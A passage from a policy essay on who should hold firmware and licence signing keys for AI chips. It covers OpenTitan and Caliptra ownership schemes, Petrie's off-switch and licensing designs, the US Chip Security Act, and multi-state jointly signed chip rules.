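1. The seller wipes any secrets and sends the chip an unlock command signed with the seller's unlock key. The command includes a number unique to that chip and that period of ownership, so nobody can reuse it elsewhere.
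2. The buyer creates at least three key pairs: one for signing code, one for a future unlock command and one for approving the next owner.
3. The seller signs the buyer's public keys. The manufacturer can do this instead.
4. The chip restarts and checks that signature. It then erases the seller's code and data, creates a new secret for the buyer and stores the buyer's public keys.
5. The chip tries to start the buyer's code. If the signature is valid, the chip disables the seller's keys and locks itself to the buyer.

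If the buyer's keys are faulty, the chip stays unlocked and the seller's keys remain, so the parties can try again.

The manufacturer can approve a new owner for an unlocked chip, but it has no command for unlocking one that belongs to somebody else. This protects owners against a forced transfer, but if a cloud company went bankrupt and lost its unlock key, its creditors could not pass the chips to a buyer in the normal way. The manufacturer also signs the program that enforces the lock, so it could presumably sign a version that ignored the lock, although somebody would still have to install it.

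An exporter might like a variant in which only the manufacturer can approve a new owner, since buyers could then not formally resell a chip without telling the manufacturer. But a smuggler could sell the private keys along with the chips, and the hardware would record no change of owner. OpenTitan also has a fixed-owner mode that allows no transfers, and it has the same gap.

### Caliptra: two signatures on one release

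OpenTitan lets the owner write the later code, while Caliptra can require both the vendor and the owner to approve the same code. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia founded Caliptra in 2022, according to Microsoft's announcement *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025). Two of the four run very large clouds, which probably explains why the design lets an owner check a supplier's firmware.

The format that CHIPS Alliance specifies has room for four signatures, two from each party. With the owner's check in use, a release goes through these steps:

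1. The vendor signs the release with both of its keys.
2. The owner examines the release and adds two more signatures, along with the owner's public keys.
3. When the machine starts, the surrounding chip loads a fingerprint of the owner's keys into a register.
4. Caliptra checks the owner's keys and signatures as well as the vendor's, and runs the firmware only if every check succeeds.

The machine runs new firmware only if both the vendor and the owner have signed it. The fingerprint of the owner's keys is in a register rather than in the vendor's fuses, so a new owner can use different keys. But this also means that whoever controls what goes into the register decides who counts as the owner. If the vendor's firmware elsewhere on the chip fills the register, the vendor could substitute the fingerprint of its own keys and pass both checks without the owner.

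### Three positions for the owner of an AI chip

An owner without a key can already refuse an update by not installing it. Requiring the owner's signature adds protection against other people who might install one, such as an intruder, a dishonest employee or a customer who controls the driver.

| Event | Owner has the only firmware key | Chipmaker and owner must both sign | Owner has no key |
|---|---|---|---|
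| The owner wants to remove a licence check | The owner can do it alone | The chipmaker has to agree | The chipmaker has to agree |
| The chipmaker wants a stricter limit | The owner has to agree | The owner has to agree | Somebody has to install the release |
| A thief with the chipmaker's key attacks the owner | The stolen key is useless | The owner's signature is still missing | The forgery runs once an intruder installs it |
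| A thief with the chipmaker's key sells the owner a forgery | The owner doesn't need it | The owner signs it too, and it runs | It runs |

An owner who alone holds the key has the best protection against a hostile supplier and can refuse any limit they dislike. This arrangement suits Jetson-based robots, where nobody is trying to restrict the robot maker. For a chip under export controls, it would amount to having no controls in the firmware.

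The last row shows that requiring the owner's signature doesn't stop the chipmaker from loosening a limit when the owner agrees to it. The requirement protects the owner, and a regulator shouldn't count it as a second safeguard on the rules. The chip would also have to require a third party's signature to stop the chipmaker and the owner from loosening a limit together.

### Can a veto survive mandatory rules?

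Suppose a chip's communication with other chips is capped at 600 gigabytes a second, and every change to the cap needs the owner's signature. One regulator proposes 400, then a more permissive one proposes 900, then a third proposes 500. The owner signs only the increase to 900. An owner with an unrestricted veto would let limits loosen over time but never tighten.

So a veto over everything isn't compatible with rules that have to change. Narrower vetoes can be:

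- The owner can refuse new code, but each licence specifies a minimum firmware version. Refusing is then possible but expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, an owner of 10,000 chips would lose $480,000 a day once the licences ran out.
- The owner approves code that accepts any cap between, say, 300 and 900. The regulator can then move the cap within that range by signed policy update, without asking again.
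- The rule is in fixed hardware from the day of sale, and the veto covers only what comes later. This is the most predictable for both sides, but nobody can correct a badly chosen limit.

Schoen would probably have called the first of these a sham. When the industry argued that attestation was voluntary, he replied that people can't realistically decline when the services they need depend on it. His objection is weaker here because refusing can still protect the owner. Suppose a Korean company suspects that a new release would copy its model's weights to a foreign intelligence agency. If it has a veto, it can reject the release and let its chips stop, losing the use of the hardware but keeping the weights secret. Otherwise, an intruder could install the release while the chips were running.

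An owner's veto over firmware therefore protects confidentiality much better than supply. It removes part of Anderson's red button, because a foreign government that compelled the chipmaker to sign a disabling release would still lack the owner's signature. But that government could still disable the chips by having the licences withheld. A state worried about being cut off needs a share in the licence key, or a stock of licences, more than a veto over firmware.

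The second option looks like the best general arrangement. As with a contract, the buyer knows the worst permitted limit before paying, and the veto is reserved for new code, where a hidden function could do the most harm. The owner would still need to know what the code does, and few owners could review GPU firmware even if Nvidia showed it to them. Small owners might rely on an auditor or on a large cloud company that had already approved the same release. Some owners would also refuse or ignore urgent security fixes, which is another reason for licences to require a minimum version.

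### Cloud companies and their tenants

In 2003 the owner of a PC was usually the person using it. Most people who use an AI chip today rent it from its owner, a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon that they may have good reason to distrust. A hospital that sends patient records to a rented GPU wants proof that the cloud company hasn't altered the firmware to copy them. Schoen designed the owner override to protect ordinary users, but in a data center it would let the cloud company forge that proof.

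Schoen considered owners who weren't users. He wrote that a corporation could own its employees' computers and keep the override to itself, so it could still enforce its policies on staff. That works because the data on those machines is mostly the employer's, whereas a cloud customer's data doesn't belong to the cloud provider.

The Trusted Computing Group faced a similar question over mobile phones, which network operators wanted to treat as part of their networks. According to Stanford CIS, its answer was to divide the functions, so that each owner controlled only the appropriate ones, but it didn't say who would decide what was appropriate. For rented AI chips, a workable division might be:

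- The cloud company co-signs firmware, because it is responsible for the hardware and has staff who can test a release.
- The tenant has no firmware key, but receives true reports and sends data only to chips whose firmware it accepts.
- Neither can change what the chip reports.

Tenants shouldn't have a firmware key on shared chips, since someone who rented a GPU for an afternoon could leave behind code that spied on the next customer. An AI company that leases a whole data center for five years, however, could take over the owner's key for the length of the lease. A transfer like OpenTitan's would erase the previous party's code and data both at the start and at the end. The lease would have to require the AI company to unlock the chips when it ends, because under OpenTitan's rules the cloud company couldn't take them back by itself.

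A tenant can protect its secrets by withholding data, but that doesn't enforce public rules. If a cloud company and a large tenant both wanted more computing than a licence allowed, the tenant would accept firmware that didn't check the limit. The regulator would have to demand its own reports, and could also send inspectors. Inspections are easier with a handful of cloud companies than with thousands of private owners.

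## Proposals that give the keys to a chipmaker or one government

Researchers who design licensing for AI chips explain in detail how a chip should check a licence, but few specify who should sign it. Most assume a regulator of some kind. The US Congress is considering a chip security bill that does not assign the keys to anyone. If nobody decides who should hold the keys, chipmakers will keep the ones they already have.

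### What the designs leave open

CNAS and RAND, another American think tank, proposed offline licensing in separate reports in 2024. As O'Gara and colleagues summarise it, RAND's version combines licences, meters and "throttling actions" that slow or stop an unlicensed chip. RAND also proposed a "fixed set", a group of chips that can exchange data at high speed only with one another. A fixed set needs no licence key, because the original chips need no further authorisation after the sale. But someone would have to authorise each replacement for a failed chip, and chips in large clusters fail fairly often.

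CNAS classified attackers who tamper with chips by how much they would spend and how much they feared discovery. This classification also helps with choosing a key holder. A company that values its reputation may be a good enough custodian against smugglers who spend little and want to stay hidden, but it offers much less protection against a government that openly orders it to sign.

O'Gara and colleagues call the signer a "license provider" in one place and a regulatory authority in another. They regard issuing licences as mainly a policy question, and suggest that engineers design systems that let several parties issue licences together, so that policymakers have that option.

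In the 2024 firmware design, Petrie advised more firmly that chipmakers should probably not decide who gets a licence, because they have a conflict of interest. Petrie's example is a company that avoids refusing customers because refusals bring bad publicity. Money is probably the stronger motive. If a chip costs $30,000, a customer's planned order for another 10,000 is worth $300 million, and a refusal could send that order to a competitor.

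Petrie would have chip owners apply directly to the regulator, through a website or even by email. The chipmaker would at most deliver the licences. To guard against a stolen key, the chip could require signatures from several regulators, or from two-thirds of an approved group. Petrie also wants outside auditors to review the design, since a chipmaker would prefer one that is cheap and doesn't disturb its customers. These measures keep the chipmaker out of individual licensing decisions, but it still signs the firmware and could replace the regulator's key.

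### Off-switches in the circuits

A later design takes that power away from the chipmaker. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block sets its usage allowance to zero and generates a random number.
2. The chip's owner sends that number to the authorizer, who signs a licence valid for that number only.
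3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring, then increases its allowance.
4. The block does a small but essential job, such as routing data, and deducts from the allowance each time. At zero it stops.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5% of a chip like the H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. No firmware update can change the public key, so whoever holds the licence key ultimately decides whether the chip runs. The chipmaker could still cheat while designing the chip, so Petrie recommends auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips.

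Petrie leaves the choice of authorizer outside the paper's scope, but a footnote suggests domestic regulators or countries that have joined an international agreement. Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the key, and giving different batches of chips different keys. The paper also advises the holders to keep encrypted backups in several places, because losing every copy would disable the chips permanently.

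The random numbers make custody harder. An authority can't sign licences at a quarterly ceremony, because each one is tied to a number that a block has just generated. Petrie's example has 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licences per block per day. That is 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second, which would take 23 HSMs signing 1,000 times a second each. The key would have to be in constant use, and every chip that lost power would need new licences before it could work again. Petrie suggests licences that last for days and emergency delivery by satellite or on physical storage devices. Even so, the design suits a signer with experience of running servers around the clock.

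Giving each batch its own key would also be awkward, because chips printed with the same masks (the stencils for their circuits) have the same wiring. A new key would require a new mask for at least one layer. Batches would probably be large, and a stolen key would stay valid on every chip in its batch unless the designer had built in a way to revoke it.

Chandra and colleagues give the most attention to who decides. In their 2026 model, people affected by an AI agent contribute a special currency for or against letting it run. Each side's score is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If five supporters give 4 each and one objector gives 36, the supporters score (5 × 2)² = 100 and the objector scores 36. The supporters win because there are more of them, even though they gave only 20 in total.

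Somebody then has to sign a licence that carries out the result. Chandra and colleagues don't choose a signer, and a dishonest one could ignore the vote. Their design limits the damage, because the hardware caps the amount of computing any licence can allow.

### The Chip Security Act

In 2025 Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic US congressman, was planning legislation to check that exported chips were where they should be and to stop unlicensed chips from starting. The second measure, which did not make it into a bill, would have required someone to sign the licences.

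The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsored, focuses on location. An early draft did not require kill switches and put off slowing chips down until after a feasibility study, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The Senate version of May 2025, as published by the U.S. Congress, defined a "chip security mechanism" in one sentence and gave no examples.

In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, from the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, its Republican sponsor. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, then proposed adding a version to the annual defence bill. It lists these mechanisms:

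- periodic inspections or inventories where the chips are installed
- periodic statements from an American company, or another organisation that the Commerce Department trusts, that it can account for all its chips
- location checks, in which a chip answers a message from a trusted server and the delay shows how far away it could be
- any other method that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

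Unlike inspections and company statements, a location check needs at least two kinds of signing key. Each chip signs its answers with its own private key, and the chipmaker's firmware key protects the code that does the signing. Huizenga's amendment doesn't specify who would hold the firmware key, certify the chips' keys or run the trusted server, so by default the chipmaker would keep signing firmware. Commerce could set requirements, verify where chips are and keep a register of their users, but it wouldn't hold the keys.

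The amendment doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (which disables a chip outside a permitted area) or a location check that needs new hardware. It doesn't ban such requirements either. Another clause preserves Commerce's other powers under export law, so the department could presumably still make a licence check a condition of a particular export.

Commerce would have a year from enactment to require the basic mechanisms. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. Rehman, who has no legal training, also notes that Commerce "may" require them, where the 2025 version used "shall". Similarly, the March text required Commerce to make companies report chips that fail their checks, while Huizenga's amendment only allows it to.

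The Act was not yet law in early December 2026. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July to put three export control measures into the defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed its own defence bill by mid-October. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quoted a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee supported a set of chip bills that committee members wanted to include in the defence bill. The final wording may differ from Huizenga's amendment.

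### Is location checking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Foster gave a different account to MIT Technology Review in November, recalling that Nvidia's representatives responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't answer the magazine's requests for comment.

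This is one politician's memory of private conversations about his own bill, but other evidence supports it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says Nvidia had already called location checks in software "technically feasible to develop". The Fund also cites working prototypes on the H100. Nvidia now demands proof of location from foreign cloud companies.

Trade associations have also argued that the technology needs validation "at a global deployment scale" before any law requires it. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since companies can't test the technology at that scale without deploying it. The associations have a point about smugglers, who will try harder to fool the checks than Nvidia's ordinary customers. But a gradual rollout, starting in the countries where smuggling is most common, would be better than waiting, and Huizenga's amendment lets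 Commerce vary its requirements by region.

### Chipmaker or government?

The table compares a US chipmaker with the US government, assuming that each would hold both the firmware key and the licence key.

| | Chipmaker | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Wrote the firmware and can test it | Has long experience of guarding keys, but little of GPU firmware |
| Speed of patching | Can fix, test and sign within one company | Must review each release or sign it on trust |
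| Conflict of interest | Loses sales when it refuses a customer | May favour its own industry or use licences in a trade dispute |
| Accountability | Answers mainly to shareholders and customers | Answers to courts, the legislature and voters, though it can keep secrets |
| Foreign buyers' trust | Limited, because its government can give it orders | Lower still, because the government can act directly |
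| Change of government | Keeps its staff, but may receive new orders | New leaders can change the signing policy themselves |

The case for letting the chipmaker hold the firmware key is strongest when a security flaw needs fixing. If researchers discover that one cloud customer can read another's data, the engineers who wrote the firmware can repair it, test it on every chip model and sign it, perhaps within a week. A government that held the key could sign the repair without reviewing it, which would add little protection, or review it while the chips stayed vulnerable.

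The Commerce bureau that enforces export controls would also struggle to find the staff. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls the bureau's resources "extremely constrained". The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would require ten more full-time employees to write rules, process applications and look for unlicensed exporters. The NSA has far more experience with keys, but foreign buyers would be unlikely to welcome an intelligence agency as the signer.

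These arguments support leaving the firmware key with the chipmaker, but they give little support for letting it hold the licence key, because an official can judge whether a buyer is a front for a smuggler without knowing how a GPU works. A chipmaker with the licence key could also charge extra for particular uses or punish customers who also bought from a rival. O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers train AI on Nvidia's cheaper gaming chips in breach of its terms, and that hardware controls could help a company enforce those terms.

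The argument for giving the keys to a government is that somebody has to refuse profitable customers when public safety requires it. O'Gara and colleagues expect public bodies to do this better than companies under pressure from competitors. A rejected applicant can also go to court, and a legislature can question the officials responsible.

But governments care about sales too. Huizenga's amendment would let Commerce waive the security requirements if they put an "undue burden" on American competitiveness. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that regulators with too much control over chips could suppress legitimate business or restrict personal freedoms. A government with the licence key should therefore publish its criteria, give reasons for each refusal and let an independent court review it quickly.

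Elections are a harder problem, because a new government can reverse the previous one's policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration published worldwide limits on AI chip exports, and the Trump administration withdrew them in May, two days before companies had to comply. A change in export rules mostly affects future sales, but a new government with the licence key could also stop chips that foreign customers had already paid for. If a buyer estimated the risk of a cutoff at 2% a year, the risk over five years would be almost 10%, enough to make a competitor's chips more attractive.

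Chipmaker custody reassures foreign buyers only a little, because the same government can pressure the company, though the company has a commercial reason to resist. Distrust can also arise without any licence key. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chips, citing American proposals for tracking. Nvidia denied that the chips had back doors and argued publicly against kill switches.

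If one country has to hold both keys, splitting them as Petrie does looks better than giving both to the same organisation. The government would sign licences and the chipmaker would sign firmware, with the licence check in fixed hardware so that the chipmaker couldn't remove it. This would deal with the chipmaker's conflict of interest over sales and keep firmware repairs fast. Buyers in South Korea or Germany would still depend on the United States for both licences and firmware.

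## Proposals that share the keys among states

A country that doesn't want to depend on the United States could ask that any change to a chip's rules require its signature too, so that no change takes effect until several governments agree. Researchers have proposed this since at least 2024, and two of them have described in some detail how governments might use this power against each other.

### From training runs to firmware

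*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes an early proposal for joint signing, in which Sastry and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a large training run should start only after every required party had signed for it. The survey compares this to the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. It attributes a similar idea to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), which sets out a plan to let only countries with certified AI regulation import advanced chips.

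*Memo* (2024), published on the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's website, applied joint signing to firmware. It proposed chips that check their own workloads against rules set by several governments. Those governments would renew the firmware through regular updates.

The firmware signers approve the rules for every job, including training runs that are each signed separately, so they again have the final say.

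### How the chip counts signatures

The fullest design is a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss its use between states in *Part III* of a series for the British research agency ARIA. A flexHEG device pairs an AI chip with a small "guarantee processor" that monitors the workload and can stop it. A sealed enclosure surrounds both and disables the chip if someone tries to break in. The factory loads the guarantee processor with the public keys of the approvers, which are the states or blocs that must agree to updates.

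In the companion report on the technology, Petrie and Aarne present their k-of-n update check as a short program. The processor hashes the new firmware and goes through the signatures one at a time. It skips any signer who isn't on its list of approvers, and any approver it has already counted. It verifies each remaining signature and accepts the update as soon as it has counted k valid ones.

Suppose k is three and an update arrives with valid signatures from the United States, China, the United States again, an unknown company and the European Union. The count goes 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, and the processor accepts the update at the fifth signature.

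The program doesn't check dates or version numbers, so other code has to. An extension of old firmware would presumably be a separate signed message containing the firmware's hash and a later expiry date.

### Unanimous rules that expire

Aarne and Petrie start from a simple configuration in which every approver must sign any change to the rules. Each update expires after a set time, for example three months, measured by a clock in the device. The device then locks unless its owner has installed a newer update or a smaller group of approvers, such as a majority, has extended the current one. The first versions might last only a month, so that bugs don't persist for long.

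Like Petrie's licences, the expiry date forces owners to install rules they dislike. But each licence covers one chip, while an extension covers a whole firmware version, so an approver that refuses an extension stops its own chips as well as everyone else's.

Without forced updates, states could report which version their chips run and threaten to retaliate against any state that fell behind. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could wait to install an update until its rivals had done so, and would then be the only one still able to do what the new rules forbid.

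Requiring unanimity stops one group from writing rules for its own benefit, but it also lets the most risk-tolerant approver set the threshold for action. Suppose three approvers would restrict a new training method once they put the yearly chance of a disaster at 1%, 3% and 10% respectively. If they all agree on the evidence, the restriction passes only when their estimate reaches 10%. Adding a fourth approver could raise that threshold but not lower it. For this reason, and for speed, Aarne and Petrie prefer a small group of major powers, with smaller states sharing one approver's key.

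Their main alternative to a veto is a supermajority vote, in which states can have different numbers of votes. A large enough majority could then slow down a type of chip used mainly by the outvoted state, or threaten to do so to make that state share its technology. Major powers would probably refuse to join without enough votes to block decisions, which would bring back the veto. They might accept fewer votes if they couldn't predict which states would be outvoted.

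### Three blocs and a deadline

Suppose an American, a Chinese and a European bloc are the only approvers, all three must sign any change to the rules, and the current rules expire on 31 March. The number of signatures needed to extend the rules then determines how many blocs must refuse to sign in order to shut the chips down.

| | One signature extends | Two signatures extend | Three signatures extend |
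|---|---|---|---|
| Change the rules | All three together | All three together | All three together |
| Block a change | Any one | Any one | Any one |
| Keep the old rules running | Any one | Any two | All three together |
| Shut chips down by refusing to extend | All three together | Any two | Any one |
| Chance of an accidental shutdown at each deadline | 0.1% | 2.8% | 27% |

The last row assumes each bloc has an independent 10% chance of missing a deadline. With a deadline every three months, the three-signature rule would stop the chips about once a year by accident.

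Suppose the American and European blocs want to ban a dangerous training method and China refuses. If an extension needs only one signature, China can keep the old rules running indefinitely. If it needs two, the other blocs can refuse to sign until China accepts the ban. They could use the same threat to demand something unrelated to safety. If all three must sign, China can also threaten to withhold its signature.

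Most of these threats would hurt the bloc that made them, since its own chips would also stop. Aarne and Petrie worry most about an approver that has secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips. That approver could refuse every extension and keep using its own chips while its rivals' chips locked.

They also suggest that the ability to stop everything could be a benefit, because AI development would then continue only with the consent of every major power. They think this would work better if the veto covered research chips but not the chips that run hospitals or power grids.

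Requiring two signatures seems best in theory, because no bloc can stop the chips or prolong the old rules alone. But the American and European blocs are allies, so in practice China would be giving them the power to stop the chips together. A Chinese government that feared being cut off would probably insist on the one-signature rule, which makes cheating easier.

### Secret extensions

Even after all three blocs sign stricter rules, one could quietly sign an extension of the old version for a few of its own data centers. The chips there could not detect that newer rules exist. A signature proves that a state approved something, but proving that it has not approved something else would take evidence from every device that contains its private key, as Petrie and Aarne point out.

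Aarne and Petrie offer three remedies:

- An extension could require more signatures, but this makes hostage-taking easier.
- Chips could report their firmware version and refuse to return to an older one. But a state could claim that some chips were lost in transit and use them in a secret data center.
- Each approver could keep its signing key in a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting updates. The details still need research.

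The third remedy works only if no copy of the key exists elsewhere, so the other blocs would have to watch each key being generated. A public log would also help. If chips accepted an extension only with proof that it was in a log with independent witnesses, the other blocs would discover the extension soon after it was signed. They couldn't cancel it, but they could demand an inspection or refuse further cooperation. With a log, the one-signature rule looks like the most realistic choice for rivals, although any one of them could still keep outdated rules in force.

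### Fallback rules and ratchets

A chip could keep some of its functions after its firmware expires. Aarne and Petrie describe a "baseline ruleset", which they compare to a bill of rights. Under these rules, a chip could still run anything in a small cluster with slow outside connections, and perhaps any AI model that the authorities had once approved as safe. For example, a hospital could keep using its diagnostic model during a dispute between the blocs.

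This would greatly weaken a threat to withhold signatures and might make extensions unnecessary. It could also make supermajority voting more acceptable, though Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major power would agree to lose access to frontier research indefinitely.

It is hard to decide how much the fallback should allow. Owners can ignore new rules and let their firmware expire if it allows too much, but an expiry is almost as bad as a shutdown if it allows too little. The fallback also has to be permanent for the promise to be credible, so nobody could repair a security flaw in it without the owners' help. An attacker would only need to let the firmware expire to reach the flawed version. Aarne and Petrie expect early devices to lack the fallback because it is hard to build.

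A ratchet is a promise that rules will only become more permissive. The easiest way to make one is not to force updates, so owners install a new version only if they gain from it. Buyers then know the strictest rules they will ever face. Aarne and Petrie imagine governments adopting a ratchet after a serious AI accident, starting with a ban on all large workloads and adding exceptions as they learn what is safe.

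But a limit that never tightens becomes weaker as training methods improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, after four years a limit of 10²⁴ operations would allow a model that would have needed about 8 × 10²⁵ at the start. A ratchet therefore suits rules that begin much stricter than necessary, and few governments would agree to such rules before an accident.

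### Would a state keep to the rules?

Aarne and Petrie also model whether two rival powers would honour an agreement. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1, and the value of losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If W is the value of winning the race, c is the chance that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe, and p is the first cheater's chance of winning if it doesn't, cheating pays only when

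W × (1 − c) × p > 1

With W at 1.5 and c at 10%, a state would need a better than 74% chance of winning for cheating to be worthwhile. If winning were worth twice as much as cooperating, a 56% chance would be enough. The model probably overstates how safe cooperation is, because most governments would rather lose to a rival than see a catastrophe, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge.

Jointly signed rules prevent cheating while the hardware is secure, but they can raise p if it fails. If one state finds a way to unlock its chips, its rival's chips stay locked, and under a unanimity rule the cheater can veto the update that would unlock them. If this raises p from 60% to 80%, the expected value of cheating under the first set of figures rises from 0.81 to 1.08, so a state that would have cooperated now gains by cheating.

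Under an agreement based only on verification, chips report what they do but don't enforce anything, so the other side can respond as soon as it detects a violation. Aarne and Petrie, who designed the scheme for sharing the firmware key, conclude that a verification agreement would probably be more stable than sharing the key if detection is fast. This is a serious objection to their scheme. The main counterargument is that a verification agreement can collapse overnight, leaving both sides free to use all their chips for whatever they had banned.

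### No prototype yet

*Memo* expressed hope for convincing prototypes of flexHEG chips by the end of 2025. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed flexHEG as plausible but without a working prototype. It gave multiparty control of training runs its lowest rating, "speculative", and found no prototype of that either. It listed four open questions: how to manage the keys, what happens when a signer doesn't respond, who chooses the signers and how much delay they would add.

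Aarne and Petrie's extensions answer the second question for firmware, but not for training runs. Building an enclosure that can resist a government with the chip in its own laboratory is harder than counting signatures, since Caliptra already checks two before it starts. The delay seems the least troubling, because a day's wait hardly matters to a run that lasts months.

Deployment would also be slow. The survey cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would come into use only after another four years, for a total of five and a half to eight years. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) adds that makers can't fit location checks or offline licensing to many chips already in use, because those chips lack the firmware to support them.

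### What the draft treaties leave out

Treaty proposals often assume that somebody can stop a chip remotely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six include kill switches or offline licensing, and four require an authority to approve training in advance. The comparison has no category for who would hold the keys, and institutional design is outside its scope.

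Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, have written one of the most detailed draft treaties. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Smaller runs above 10²² need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. This is much like Sastry and colleagues' proposal, but with written approval instead of keys.

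The draft also mentions "remote deactivation capabilities" that would let an Executive Council disable chips if it couldn't verify that their owners were complying. The United States and China would be the council's first members and would decide by consensus. The article on deactivation doesn't assign the keys, and two readings of it lead to opposite results:

- If the council has to send a signed order to switch chips off, China can veto an order against Chinese chips, and the United States can protect its own.
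- If chips need regular signed permission to keep running, either country can stop all of them by refusing to renew it.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as an example of a possible agreement. In a conference paper with the same title, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) say that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist. Negotiators could settle many details later, but they would have to choose between these two readings before anyone designed the chips.

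### What an international body would need

The international body that Aarne and Petrie describe would set the chip standard, oversee factories, register chips and decide which ones the rules cover. In their basic configuration, each approver is a state with its own key. A treaty could instead give the body the only key and have its staff sign whatever the members agreed. That would be simpler for small countries. But a national veto would then be only a voting rule, and dishonest staff could ignore it, as could a host government that seized the building. Major powers would probably want to keep their own keys.

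The body could still add a signature to show that its engineers had reviewed a release. If chips required that signature, the body would become another approver with a veto.

**Staff and sites.** Aarne and Petrie suggest that each major bloc keep a representative at every factory in the supply chain at all times. Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, so three blocs would need about 15 per factory. If the body held a key, it would also need signing staff and at least two secure sites, preferably in different blocs. It would need legal immunity as well, so that it could refuse a host government's orders.

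If a factory loaded the wrong public keys, its chips would accept signatures from whoever held the matching private keys. To catch this, Aarne and Petrie propose detailed testing of about one finished device in 1,000. This would have a 63% chance of catching at least one device from a bad batch of 1,000, but only about a 10% chance with a bad batch of 100. They also want every guarantee processor to undergo automated tests, which could include reading its list of approvers' keys.

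Each bloc would need engineers who could review the source code and build the firmware themselves. If a review took six weeks of a three-month lifetime, the blocs would have about seven weeks left to negotiate. Urgent repairs could require fewer signatures, but somebody would have to decide whether a release was only a repair.

Some states might distrust any existing design. Aarne and Petrie recall the suspicion that the NSA deliberately weakened an American standard for generating random numbers. They suggest either a new joint design, in which engineers justify every choice to the other side, or two guarantee processors in each device, one from each bloc, which must agree before anything runs. Using two processors might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the device's cost, and a hidden fault in either one could stop the chip.

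Scher and colleagues' draft requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to hand over its large clusters of chips or permanently disable them. It would also be important to deal with the state's key. Under a unanimity rule, an update that removes an approver needs that approver's signature, so a state that left on bad terms could refuse to sign and block every future change to the rules.

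The approvers could prepare for this by signing extra versions of each release, one for every possible departure. Three blocs would need three extra versions, each leaving out one bloc's key. The body would lock these away until they were needed, but anyone who got hold of one could use it to expel a member that did not want to leave.

Even this wouldn't remove the key from the departing state's chips, because that state wouldn't install the new version. If extensions need two signatures, its chips would lock within three months unless another approver also signed. If they need only one, it could keep its chips running under the old rules indefinitely. It still couldn't loosen those rules without the other approvers, so to escape the rules it would have to break the enclosure or make new chips.
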